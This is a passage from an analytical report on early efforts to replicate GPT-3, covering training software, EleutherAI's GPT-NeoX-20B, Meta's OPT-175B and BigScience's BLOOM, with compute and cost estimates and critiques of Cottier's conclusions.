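| FLM-101B | 192 | over 160 | at least 51.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because developers do not all count repeated operations in the same way.

The Israeli company AI21 Labs also used both tools, for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model. The choice of parallelism affected the model's design. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic-1*, cite a theory that a model of this size should have about 80 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. They chose 76, partly because the stages of a pipeline need equal amounts of work. BigScience likewise had to choose a vocabulary size that divided evenly among its chips.

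### How far the tools replace skill

A graduate student at Brown University who had replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that, with the Megatron code and enough money, a high-school student could train such a model. Cottier thought the same logic applied to GPT-3 once NVIDIA had published its 2021 recipe. That is a big step from GPT-2, whose training state fits on a single modern chip. A student training GPT-2 could use plain data parallelism and avoid most of the choices described above, but nobody can train GPT-3 that way.

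Sid Black, who contributed more than anyone else to training GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that he had found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. But he called Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have had both tools. Black had far more experience than a high-school student, so his difficulty with the tools is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with money could have trained such a model.

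Other users also had to do engineering work of their own. Lieber and colleagues trained Jurassic-1-Jumbo on more than 800 chips over many months, and say that splitting the model required solutions beyond packages such as DeepSpeed. BigScience had to change how its software launched work on the chips and grouped parameters before it could use all 384 of its chips. A bug in PyTorch's data loader then contributed to stoppages of five to ten hours. Cottier estimated that about 40 per cent (90% CI: 15–60%) of the people on a GPT-3-like project needed to be infrastructure engineers, even though such tools existed for most of the projects he studied.

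He nevertheless judged that Megatron-LM significantly lowered the skill needed to start such a project. His main reason was that so many of his cases used it. Popularity is weak evidence for that, because a tool can speed up every developer without helping the less skilled catch up. Meta, for example, had plenty of good engineers and still used the code, presumably because it saved time.

Utilisation is a better test. With the help of shared code, BLOOM and FLM-101B both reached the 50 per cent that Cottier's cost model assumes for a leading lab. The model assumes 30 per cent for a small team. At 50 per cent, that team's compute bill would fall from $8.6 million to about $5.2 million. The figures suggest that the shared tools closed much of the utilisation gap, though not on their own, since BigScience had trained other models before BLOOM.

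In Cottier's model, inexperienced teams also use extra compute on trial runs and failures, and Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed did less to reduce this. Megatron-LM can split a model efficiently across chips, but engineers still have to decide what to do when the loss suddenly rises halfway through training, as it did in Meta's run.

Cottier also argued that being able to change the code mattered more than getting it free. He doubted that the price would have deterred many developers if NVIDIA had sold Megatron-LM, but machine-learning projects often need to customise their tools extensively. EleutherAI and BigScience both used modified versions to train their models.

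### The diffusion cascade

Cottier placed these tools in a wider process he called a diffusion cascade. At first, one developer has a closed model that no one else fully knows how to build. Other developers then publish tools, papers, datasets and smaller models that fill in the gaps, each making the next project easier. Cottier rated, from 1 to 5, how much each of the four had sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models: 5 for open-source tools, 4 for the details that accumulate across research papers, and 3 each for smaller open models and open datasets.

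For OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues took most of their model design and training settings from the GPT-3 paper. Their rules for setting the parameters' starting values came from Megatron-LM, which included an example script for training a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of their training text came from the Pile, an open dataset compiled by EleutherAI. Black and colleagues report that AI21 Labs also used the Pile.

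Microsoft combined NVIDIA's Megatron-LM with DeepSpeed, and BigScience adapted the result for BLOOM. A later project then used BigScience's version to give BLOOM more training in Traditional Chinese. Even with this shared code, *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) describes large-scale training as a matter of "very thoughtful engineering". The team needed only data parallelism for its own 1.1-billion-parameter model, because the model fitted on one card.

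Cottier's ratings are judgements based partly on cases like these and partly on reasoning. He did not measure how many months each kind of publication saved. The categories also overlap. NVIDIA's 2021 recipe counts as published detail and the code that implemented it counts as a tool, but a developer with only one of them would have gained less, so scoring them separately is somewhat artificial. The lower rating for small models is easier to defend, because the designs were already public and a developer who wanted GPT-3's performance had to train a large model from scratch anyway.

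Cottier concluded that a lab that wants to slow the cascade would have to protect its training software, datasets and infrastructure details as well as the model. OpenAI kept its training software private, and he thought this had left a gap that Narayanan and colleagues needed time to fill. But NVIDIA has a commercial reason to help more people use the chips it sells, and one lab's secrecy can do little to stop it from doing so.

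### Training software in 2026

NVIDIA still develops Megatron-LM, and the engineering has become more complicated because many of the largest models are now sparse. Their layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Developers have to spread the experts across the chips and send each token to the right experts, in addition to the work a dense model requires.

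*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats tensor parallelism, data parallelism and full sharding as different settings of one scheme. Its version of Megatron-LM fetches the parameters for each matrix multiplication separately, whereas earlier software often waited for the parameters of a whole block of layers. The team used it to train a sparse model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at 13 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, it would take less than seven hours to perform as many operations as were used to train GPT-3.

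TorchTitan, a training library built on PyTorch's own version of full sharding, is another free option. Fan and colleagues compared it with NVIDIA's new code on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which wrote its own training software. On 256 chips, NVIDIA's code was 4 per cent faster and used 16 per cent less memory. NVIDIA's engineers ran the test and know their own product best, so a developer who chose TorchTitan for a similar job would probably have lost very little.

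The choice matters more on larger clusters. On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the new code was 25 per cent faster than Megatron-LM's older version of full sharding with 256 chips, and 55 per cent faster with 1,024. These tests cover only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training and learns from their scores, so developers also need software that generates text quickly.

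Even the newest code can train a model more slowly than an older method if a team chooses the wrong settings. Fan and colleagues tested the new code on 256 chips against an older method, a carefully tuned combination of pipeline and other parallelism. With one passage of text per microbatch, the new code ran at 601 trillion operations per second per chip and the older method at 743. With two passages, the new code ran at 944 and the older method at 698.

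## EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B: volunteers with donated compute

EleutherAI had no money, chips or paid staff when it set out to build a model as capable as GPT-3 that the public could use and study. It began as a server on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players, in July 2020, when public interest in GPT-3 peaked. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server, read the technical discussions and offer to help.

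The group first trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion. In December 2020 it started writing the code for a larger series, GPT-NeoX. It hoped to work up to 175 billion parameters but never produced a model that size. It finished training GPT-NeoX-20B on 25 January 2022 and released it in February. As far as the team knew, this was the largest dense language model that anyone could download.

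### Free chips and what the sponsors wanted

EleutherAI's first compute came from a Google programme, now called TPU Research Cloud, that gives researchers free time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The programme did not provide enough compute to train GPT-3. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* by Shevlane, Cottier's source on Google's motives, quotes a Brown University student who had replicated GPT-2. The student thought Google wanted to test its systems and to see more papers that depended on TPUs, because a company that wanted to build on that work would have to pay to use the chips. This is an outsider's guess, but it is consistent with Google's interest in promoting TPUs.

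The second sponsor was CoreWeave, a cloud company that planned to buy more NVIDIA GPUs and rent them to people training large models. It had no engineers who knew what these customers would need. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told Shevlane that EleutherAI would test the hardware and work out the requirements, CoreWeave would buy the chips, and the volunteers could train their model on them and give it away. Sid Black, the project's lead developer, told Cottier that EleutherAI had paid nothing for the compute.

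CoreWeave also got a product to sell. On 2 February, it began offering the model through GooseAI, a service that runs language models for customers (CoreWeave, 2022). EleutherAI (2022) held back the free download until seven days later to thank its compute donors.

The project used the 96 donated chips for about 2,750 hours, including tests, or 264,000 chip-hours. At $2.93 an hour, the list price Cottier used for an A100, that would have cost about $775,000, a large gift for a group of volunteers. It presumably cost CoreWeave less. In return, EleutherAI supplied engineering that CoreWeave lacked. A group without that skill would have had little to offer, so it is hard to credit the result to sponsorship alone.

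### The training run

Black and colleagues trained the model in 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, the batch size that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. That comes to 472 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. The run went through parts of the dataset a second time, and the team let it continue because the model's error on text held back from training was still falling.

Cottier put the training compute at 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^23 in round figures. The paper contains enough detail to check his estimate:

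6 × 20 billion parameters × 472 billion tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The hardware figures give a higher total of 7.4 × 10^22 operations, based on 1,830 hours of training on 96 chips, each running at 117 trillion operations per second. The settings listed in the paper explain most of the difference, because the chips recomputed activations to save memory, which would raise 5.7 × 10^22 operations to 7.6 × 10^22. The best figure for training compute is therefore about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Cottier's estimate of 9.3 × 10^22 is more than the chips could have performed in that time at the reported speed. It puts GPT-NeoX-20B at 30 per cent of GPT-3's compute, close to his threshold for a GPT-3-like model, when the true share is about 18 per cent.

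Leaving the repeated operations out of the count also lowers the team's estimated utilisation, from the 38 per cent of the chips' peak speed that the reported rate implies to about 29 per cent. Cottier's cost model assumes almost exactly this figure for a small, less experienced team.

However, EleutherAI appears to have used proportionally less compute on trial runs than a leading lab would. Tests and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours, so the whole project used 1.5 times the compute of the final run. Cottier's model allows a factor of 2 for a leading lab and 5 for a small team. Stella Biderman, the lead scientist, told Cottier that the team had already trained several smaller models and "largely knew what we were doing". It had also talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Biderman said that the team was short of compute, tested less than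 it should have and "probably got a bit lucky", so the low figure partly reflects a lack of compute.

Two parts of each layer were meant to share a step that rescales their inputs, but a mistake in the code gave each part its own. The team noticed too late to restart training. In later experiments on small models, it found no difference in performance between the two versions.

The paper has 17 authors and credits five of them with building the training infrastructure. Black told Cottier that he had made most of the contributions and that Biderman, the next largest contributor, had done less than half as much. The project therefore depended heavily on one or two people, which matters for the dispute over why it stopped.

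### How close the model came to GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to several sizes of GPT-3. Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with Curie, which they believed had 6.7 billion parameters, and DaVinci, the full 175-billion-parameter model. The figures below are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the input.

| Test | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | DaVinci |
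|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Harder school science questions (ARC) | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

InfoQ (2022), a software news site, placed the model's accuracy roughly on a straight line between Curie and DaVinci. On the seven language tests in EleutherAI's announcement, it was much closer to Curie, averaging 49.3 per cent against 48.6 for Curie and 54.0 for DaVinci. The arithmetic scores were the exception, which Black and colleagues suspected was due to the many equations in their training data. Cottier judged the model significantly worse than GPT-3 and did not count it as a replication.

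The comparison was also limited because the team could not afford to test OpenAI's models with worked examples in the input, a setting in which GPT-3 had done especially well.

### What code, data and published settings were worth

EleutherAI had to make its own dataset before it could train a large model because, according to CoreWeave, no public dataset of suitable size and quality existed at the time. The dataset, called the Pile, contains 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, academic papers, books, film subtitles, computer code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Its makers worked in their own time without funding. Removing duplicates from the web portion alone took several days of computing.

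Cottier estimated that the lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to process raw text, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks (90% CI: 1–10 weeks). He also estimated that EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner (90% CI: 1–6 months) if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code. His evidence is that the volunteers worked on their own code regularly for over a year. They would still have had to adapt OpenAI's code to CoreWeave's hardware, but they could have skipped much of the other work.

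Trying out many settings on a 20-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so the team started from those in the GPT-3 paper. For the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, it chose a value between those for OpenAI's 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. Cottier estimated that using OpenAI's published settings saved the team two weeks (90% CI: 0–6 weeks). Black and colleagues warned that the settings were almost certainly not the best for their model, since its data and design differed from GPT-3's.

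These estimates are Cottier's best guesses, and they measure calendar time in a project where most people worked far less than full time. A paid team might have written the missing code in much less than two months. Any time saved might also have been lost waiting for hardware, since EleutherAI described months of shipping delays caused by the chip shortage.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

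Cottier thought EleutherAI failed to replicate GPT-3 because CoreWeave had a limited budget and GPUs were scarce. Black partly agreed, telling him that the team had become "bottlenecked by compute" and could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs.

The size of the cluster supports them. GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory for its training state, and 96 chips with 40 gigabytes each hold 3.84 terabytes, so the model would just have fitted. But GPT-3 took about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B. At the speed EleutherAI achieved, the run would have lasted about 14 months instead of two and a half, too long to finish by February 2022. Finishing it in the same time as GPT-NeoX-20B would have taken about 530 chips.

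More chips alone might not have been enough. When Cottier questioned Black's claim in a draft, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50 per cent. Cottier thought even this was probably overconfident, because a team that has never attempted a run of that size cannot foresee its problems. He would say only that, with enough compute from the start, the team would have had a more than 20 per cent chance of succeeding by February 2022. Yet in another post in the same series he wrote that he was 65 per cent confident of it. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which shows how uncertain the team's chances were.

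cfoster0, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong who came from the EleutherAI community, disputes the main point, saying that enough compute did become available and the project stopped for other reasons. Members were reluctant to contribute to a race between AI developers, nobody was willing to lead the work, and the community had little use for such a large model. Meta then released one of its own.

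This is one person's recollection, but other evidence makes it plausible. Phang and colleagues say EleutherAI struggled to keep volunteers committed, and that people who joined a project enthusiastically sometimes drifted away or delivered late. A project that relied so much on Black would have been hard to continue without someone equally willing. Phang and colleagues also say the group had worked on AI safety from the beginning, which fits the reluctance to race.

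There was also reason to doubt that a model of GPT-3's size would be useful to the hobbyists and academics EleutherAI hoped to serve. Black and colleagues recommended running GPT-NeoX-20B on a single A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A model of GPT-3's size would need about eight of these cards, more than most of those users could afford.

The two accounts may describe different periods. Cottier and Black were explaining why EleutherAI had not replicated GPT-3 by February 2022, while cfoster0's reasons, especially Meta's release that May, mostly concern why it did not do so later. Compute is a weaker explanation for the later period. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, published in March 2022, matching GPT-3 would have taken only about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, which the same 96 chips could have supplied in under five months. But EleutherAI would have needed about two and a half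 times as many tokens as it had used for GPT-NeoX-20B.

The case is weaker evidence for compute being the main barrier than Cottier suggested. It shows that donated compute determined how large a model EleutherAI could train by early 2022, and that without the donation the group could not have trained even a 20-billion-parameter model. But the team never got to try training a 175-billion-parameter model, so the case does not show that compute mattered more than skill at that scale. If cfoster0 is right that the group lost interest in that goal, the case is also poor evidence that a lack of chips ended the attempt.

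EleutherAI's later work fits that reading. By October 2022 the group had more backers, and Phang and colleagues thanked Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the cloud company Lambda Labs, as well as CoreWeave and Google. In 2023 the group released Pythia, a family of models for studying how language models change during training. It trained them with compute from Stability AI. The largest had 12 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-NeoX-20B.

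## Meta's OPT-175B: a wealthy company tries to copy GPT-3

EleutherAI depended on volunteers and donated chips. Meta, which owns Facebook, could rent a thousand chips and already employed people who trained large models. In late 2021 its AI researchers set out to copy GPT-3 at full size so that others could study it. They announced the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry labs could apply for the parameters under a non-commercial licence.

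Meta also released the project's logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers who kept the training going. Developers usually leave such details out of their papers.

Cottier put the core team at 11 people. The contributor list in the paper by Zhang and colleagues supports this, with ten people who trained and monitored the largest model and one more who worked on the data. The paper also thanks nine others for resolving infrastructure problems, so the project needed help from outside the core team. The team was also experienced. Meta had already trained a dense model with 13 billion parameters and a sparse one with 1.1 trillion. Susan Zhang, the first-named author, had previously scaled up reinforcement learning systems at OpenAI, according to Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*.

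### 33 days of computing in two months

The team had 1,024 A100s for three months, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook. The final run used 992 of them and lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, though the computing needed only about 33 days. *OPT-175B*, an online note on the project, calculates that the run was making progress 52 to 59 per cent of the time. Cottier estimated that Meta took 78 days in all to produce the model.

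Broken hardware accounts for part of the lost time. The chips exchange results at every step, so one failed server stops the whole run. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones, or about one restart every 14 hours in total. They swapped out more than 100 servers during a run that needed only 124 at a time, assuming eight chips per server. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They lost whatever the chips had computed since that checkpoint.

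Many logbook entries are short, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." A node is a server, and 12.52a labels one stretch of the run. Another entry reads "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." Engineers had to notice a fault quickly, find the server responsible and get the job running again.

Software has since taken over much of this work. When Meta trained a later model, Llama 3 405B, on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 failures in 54 days, and automatic systems handled 99 per cent of the recoveries.

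### When the loss went up

Divergence was harder to deal with. The loss would start to rise, and unless somebody stepped in, the model would stop learning. Zhang and colleagues could rescue the run by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, but they had to pick a good checkpoint.

The team learned to watch the loss scale and the size of the activations in the last layer. Very small gradients round down to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, so the software multiplies the loss by a factor, the loss scale, before computing the gradients and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If the gradients become too large to represent, the software reduces the factor. When training diverged, the loss scale tended to fall rapidly to zero and the activations to grow sharply. The team therefore chose restart points where the loss scale was still at least 1 and the activations went on to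 shrink.

The engineers tried other repairs during the run. Early on, lowering the cap on the overall size of the gradients from 1.0 to 0.3 helped. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but the loss soon stopped improving and they switched back. A newer version of Megatron-LM kept the activations smaller and ran faster.

OpenAI had published its settings, but not what to do when training went wrong. Meta also changed some of those settings. For its largest model, it used a peak learning rate of 0.00012, twice OpenAI's, and batches about two-thirds the size. Both changes may have made training less stable.

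Other mistakes came before the final run. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a bug in the tensor-parallelism code spoiled some early experiments, and trial runs on a smaller model exposed serious problems in the dataset. The team began one full-scale attempt, run 11, then abandoned it and started again with run 12.

Tests on small models cannot reveal every problem that will appear in a large one. A talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered the limits of applying small-scale results to large models. The abstract of Zhang's 2023 seminar talk, which Fu circulated, describes the experiments as "rather haphazard" because the team had too little computing time to test every choice. Meta was therefore short of compute for experiments even with a thousand chips.

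Experienced developers still deal with loss spikes by trial and error. The team behind Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model, describes a spike after which the loss did not return to its earlier level. The writer did not know why. They tried skipping the problematic step and then a different optimiser, which looked great at first but later ran into problems.

### What GPT-3 and the copy cost

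Cottier's estimates, which leave out salaries, show how much less Meta spent on compute.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (90% CI: $5–33 million) | $1.7 million (90% CI: $1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute for the project | $49 million (90% CI: $15–130 million) | $6 million (90% CI: $4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The project totals are less reliable because Cottier assumed that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run (90% CI: 2–5 times), based on his intuition and the opinion of one researcher at an industry lab. The researcher thought preliminary work almost certainly takes at least as much compute as the final run, and would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch needed ten times as much. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* also gives a figure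 of ten times for some projects.

For OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues put the total, including experiments, smaller models and downtime, at only about twice the final run. That would be $3.4 million, below Cottier's range. But the logbook's figure of $2,500 an hour suggests a higher cost. If that figure covers all 1,024 chips, each chip cost $2.44 an hour and three months cost about $5.5 million, close to Cottier's $6 million.

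Newer chips and better utilisation explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Dividing GPT-3's training compute by the speed that each chip reaches in practice gives the time required:

V100: 3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (125 × 10^12 × 0.21) ≈ 1.2 × 10^10 seconds, or 3.3 million chip-hours

A100: 3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (312 × 10^12 × 0.47) ≈ 2.1 × 10^9 seconds, or 0.6 million chip-hours

The A100's higher peak speed reduced the chip-hours needed by a factor of 2.5, and higher utilisation reduced them by a further factor of 2.2. Google Cloud charged similar hourly prices for the two chips, so a developer's costs fell by nearly as much. At Google's list price of $2.93 an hour for an A100, 0.6 million chip-hours cost about $1.7 million, which matches Cottier's estimate. Cottier named better chips as the main cause, and later told a reader that he should have mentioned utilisation too.

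The $1.7 million estimate is probably too low. *OPT-175B* gives the run's total as 4.3 × 10^23 operations, over a third more than the formula for training compute requires, probably because the chips recomputed activations to save memory. Excluding those repeated operations, utilisation was about 35 per cent. At 147 trillion operations a second per chip, the run took about 0.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at Google's list price, just above Cottier's range. The run could have cost much less with a cheap cloud provider. *Lessons from OPT logbook* prices it at $892,000, using one such provider's rate of $1.10 an hour.

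### A smaller model with the same loss

Meta finished training nearly three months before DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, so it copied a design that soon turned out to be wasteful. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset are. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. For GPT-3, these two terms are 0.06 and 0.25, which brings the total loss to about 2.00. Most of the avoidable error therefore came from training on too little text.

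Cottier looked for the cheapest model with the same predicted loss. It has 15 billion parameters and trains on 1.17 trillion tokens, which makes the two terms 0.14 and 0.17. Its training compute is a third of GPT-3's:

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

He estimated that the final run would cost $290,000 (90% CI: $120,000–780,000) for a developer with its own chips and $960,000 (90% CI: $380,000–2.6 million) for one paying the full cloud price.

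The smaller model also needs less engineering. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes 240 gigabytes, which fits in a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. GPT-3's training state takes 35 of those chips.

Two models with the same loss can still be good at different things, but Cottier thought the comparison reasonable for two reasons. Chinchilla had beaten Gopher with equal compute, and AlexaTM 20B, an Amazon model of roughly the size and training length he had calculated, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. His estimate also came too late to help anyone copy GPT-3 by May 2022. Only DeepMind had known the new scaling laws long enough to use them by then.

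### How much money skill can save

In Cottier's formula for a project's budget, more skill yields more useful compute for the same money. He placed a start-up between the top lab, which needs about $2 million, and the small team, which needs about $10 million. The start-up had $3 million to spend on compute, at least $10 million in capital and four engineers who had each spent a year training models with billions of parameters.

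By the same reasoning, the final run alone would cost a developer about $0.5 million if it owned its chips, reached 50 per cent utilisation and had no interruptions. The cost would rise to $8.1 million if the developer paid list price, reached only 20 per cent utilisation and lost half its compute to restarts.

The formula behind these results assumes that skilled teams waste less compute and pay less for it. It ignores time, so a novice team that takes two years looks no worse than one that takes two months if they use the same compute. It also ignores wages. Cottier noted that ten engineers on $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 for six months, but $1.5–3 million if they insisted on contracts of one or two years. The upper figure would exceed a top lab's whole compute budget.

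Cottier based the top-lab estimate mostly on PaLM and the small-team estimate mostly on GPT-NeoX-20B, so OPT-175B offers a partial check. With a leading lab's values, the formula gives a cost of $1.0 million, and Cottier's $2 million allows for a higher bill. Three months of Meta's cluster would have cost about 5.5 times the formula's figure. Meta's extra computing time accounts for a factor of 1.4, its lower utilisation (not counting repeated operations) for another 1.4, and the price of the chips for 2.8. Meta appears to have rented its chips from Microsoft for about 83 per cent of Google's list price, whereas the formula assumes that a leading lab owns its chips and pays the equivalent of 30 per cent.

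That difference has little to do with how well anyone trains a model. Cottier argued that the most skilled teams tend to work at companies with their own data centres. This is often true, but it means his "talent factor" partly measures wealth. OPT-175B shows that wealth and skill don't always go together, even within a rich company.

### Was OPT-175B really a copy?

Cottier defined replication as training a new model with the same design from scratch and scoring within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just qualified, since its accuracy was about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3's on average over 14 tests. Cottier called the threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta's paper described the models as "comparable", so the definition partly depended on the claim it was meant to check.

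The paper contained warning signs. Zhang and colleagues ran OPT-175B on 16 tests with no worked examples in the input. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten, did worse on three and gave erratic results on the other three. They left two tests out of the average because each seemed to favour one of the models. When they added examples to the input, OPT's average fell behind GPT-3's. The model also responded poorly to direct instructions, often inventing a dialogue instead of following them, and it easily got stuck repeating itself.

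After Cottier published his study, readers told him that people who had used OPT-175B often found it much worse than GPT-3, or even than GPT-NeoX-20B. One reader conceded that the comparison might be unfair, since the GPT-3 that OpenAI sold in 2022 was very different from the 2020 model. Cottier replied that Meta appeared to have used OpenAI's original scores for its main tests where it could. His reply supports the benchmark comparison, but users had probably compared OPT-175B with the improved GPT-3, so their complaints are weaker evidence of how it compares with the 2020 model.

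Cottier nevertheless accepted the criticism. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely to be significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He also said that if he were starting the project again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the experiments that could show why the model fell short. The data may be one reason. The corpus had about 180 billion tokens and the training schedule ran to 300 billion, so the model saw much of its text more than once. The corpus also included a large collection of Reddit conversations and left out parts of the Pile that risked making training unstable. The repeated repairs during the run may also have done lasting harm.

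### What the correction changes

Cottier found that about 23 months passed before anyone who openly set out to copy GPT-3 succeeded. If OPT-175B does not count as a successful copy, neither of the two serious attempts he knew of had succeeded, and 23 months is a minimum.

The next candidate was GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model that Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, though it was not meant as a copy. It scored about one percentage point higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and four points higher on LAMBADA. But he had spent only about two hours on the model, and he suspected that its developers had chosen favourable tests.

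Neither figure shows how long the work takes. Meta began its final run 17 months after the GPT-3 paper and had a trained model two months later. Cottier took the long wait for a downloadable rival to GPT-3 as a sign that compute was scarce or expensive enough to hold developers back. That may be true of EleutherAI, but it is a poor explanation for Meta, which could have afforded a $6 million project much sooner and was probably held back more by its priorities.

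The correction also makes expertise look more important. Meta used about as much training compute as OpenAI and had OpenAI's published design and NVIDIA's code, but still produced a weaker model. Meta's engineers were experienced, so they may have lacked only specific knowledge, such as OpenAI's unpublished methods for preparing data. They might have worked this out themselves with more computing time for experiments.

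Cottier also gave talent a large role in his forecasts. After the Chinchilla laws cut the cost, he expected about 100 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle, but he lowered the number to 20 to account for talent.

### The cost of GPT-3's performance today

A developer using the Chinchilla formula still needs about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP to match GPT-3's loss. On A100s at the speed Meta reported, that is 200,000 chip-hours, or about $220,000 at $1.10 per chip-hour.

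The run would take far less time on newer chips. At the speed Fan and colleagues reached on NVIDIA's GB300 in 2026, it would need about 28,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on 64 chips. Even at $10 per chip-hour, it would cost less than $280,000, and a whole project that used five times as much compute would cost about $1.4 million. Fan and colleagues measured that speed on a very large sparse model, and a dense model of 15 billion parameters might run faster or slower. The estimate also leaves out all improvements in data and training methods since 2022, so the real cost is probably lower. A developer that only wants a model as good as GPT-3 can download a better one for free.

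## BLOOM and PanGu-α: early models trained with state support

Meta could pay for its own cluster, but BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, used the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face, an AI start-up, launched the project in spring 2021 with researchers from France's language-technology community, after winning a grant of computing time on the machine. BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters, and its training text covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download BLOOM, whereas people had to apply for access to OPT-175B.

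In China, Huawei had already trained PanGu-α, a model with about 200 billion parameters, with partners including Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In both projects, public bodies supplied resources and companies supplied much of the expertise, but only BLOOM received as much training as GPT-3.

### What the French grant bought

The grant was worth about €3 million. According to *BLOOM*, the final run took about three and a half months on 384 A100s and used 1.08 million chip-hours. At the Google list price that Cottier used, this would have cost $3.2 million, so the grant roughly matches the commercial price of the final run alone.

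BigScience would have found it hard to borrow more chips from Jean Zay. The machine had more than 3,100 GPUs, but only a little over 400 were A100s, according to GENCI, the public agency that owns it. BigScience took up nearly all of those, training on 384 and keeping another 32 in reserve.

Elsewhere, GENCI puts the training at 5 million hours. This larger figure may include earlier experiments. If so, the final run took about a fifth of the hours, the same share as in Cottier's cost model for a small, inexperienced team. Its share of the computation would be higher, though, because many of the earlier hours would have been on slower chips.

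Hugging Face paid for the other infrastructure and assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training. VentureBeat's *AI goes multilingual with Hugging Face's BLOOM large language model* reported that the company raised $100 million in May 2022. By then it could probably have bought the computing time itself, but the grant had come a year earlier, and a start-up might well have hesitated to spend $3 million on a model it meant to give away.

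### A failed trial and a smooth run

The final run started in March 2022, about a year after the project began. BigScience had spent several of those months training a 104-billion-parameter trial model on V100s. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the trial "a complete failure". The loss kept diverging, and the team could not fix it.

The team came to blame the number format, FP16, which stores each number in two bytes and cannot hold anything above about 65,500. Even 260 times 260 is too large. The A100 also supports BF16, another two-byte format, which can hold far larger numbers but stores them less precisely. Lower precision does less harm than a limited range, because training makes many small corrections and later steps can make up for earlier errors. Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers who had trained a 530-billion-parameter model also recommended BF16. In January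 2022 Olatunji Ruwase, a Microsoft engineer, wrote the software that let BigScience train in BF16 while still adding up the gradients at full precision.

It is hard to say whether chips or expertise solved the problem. BigScience needed newer chips to use BF16, but it also needed someone to identify the cause and write the code. A team that already knew about the fault could have saved months.

The final run went much better. One or two chips failed in a typical week, spare servers took over automatically, and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours. The loss spiked only once and soon recovered. The engineers had to step in less often than Meta's did.

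The totals show the difference. BLOOM saw 366 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

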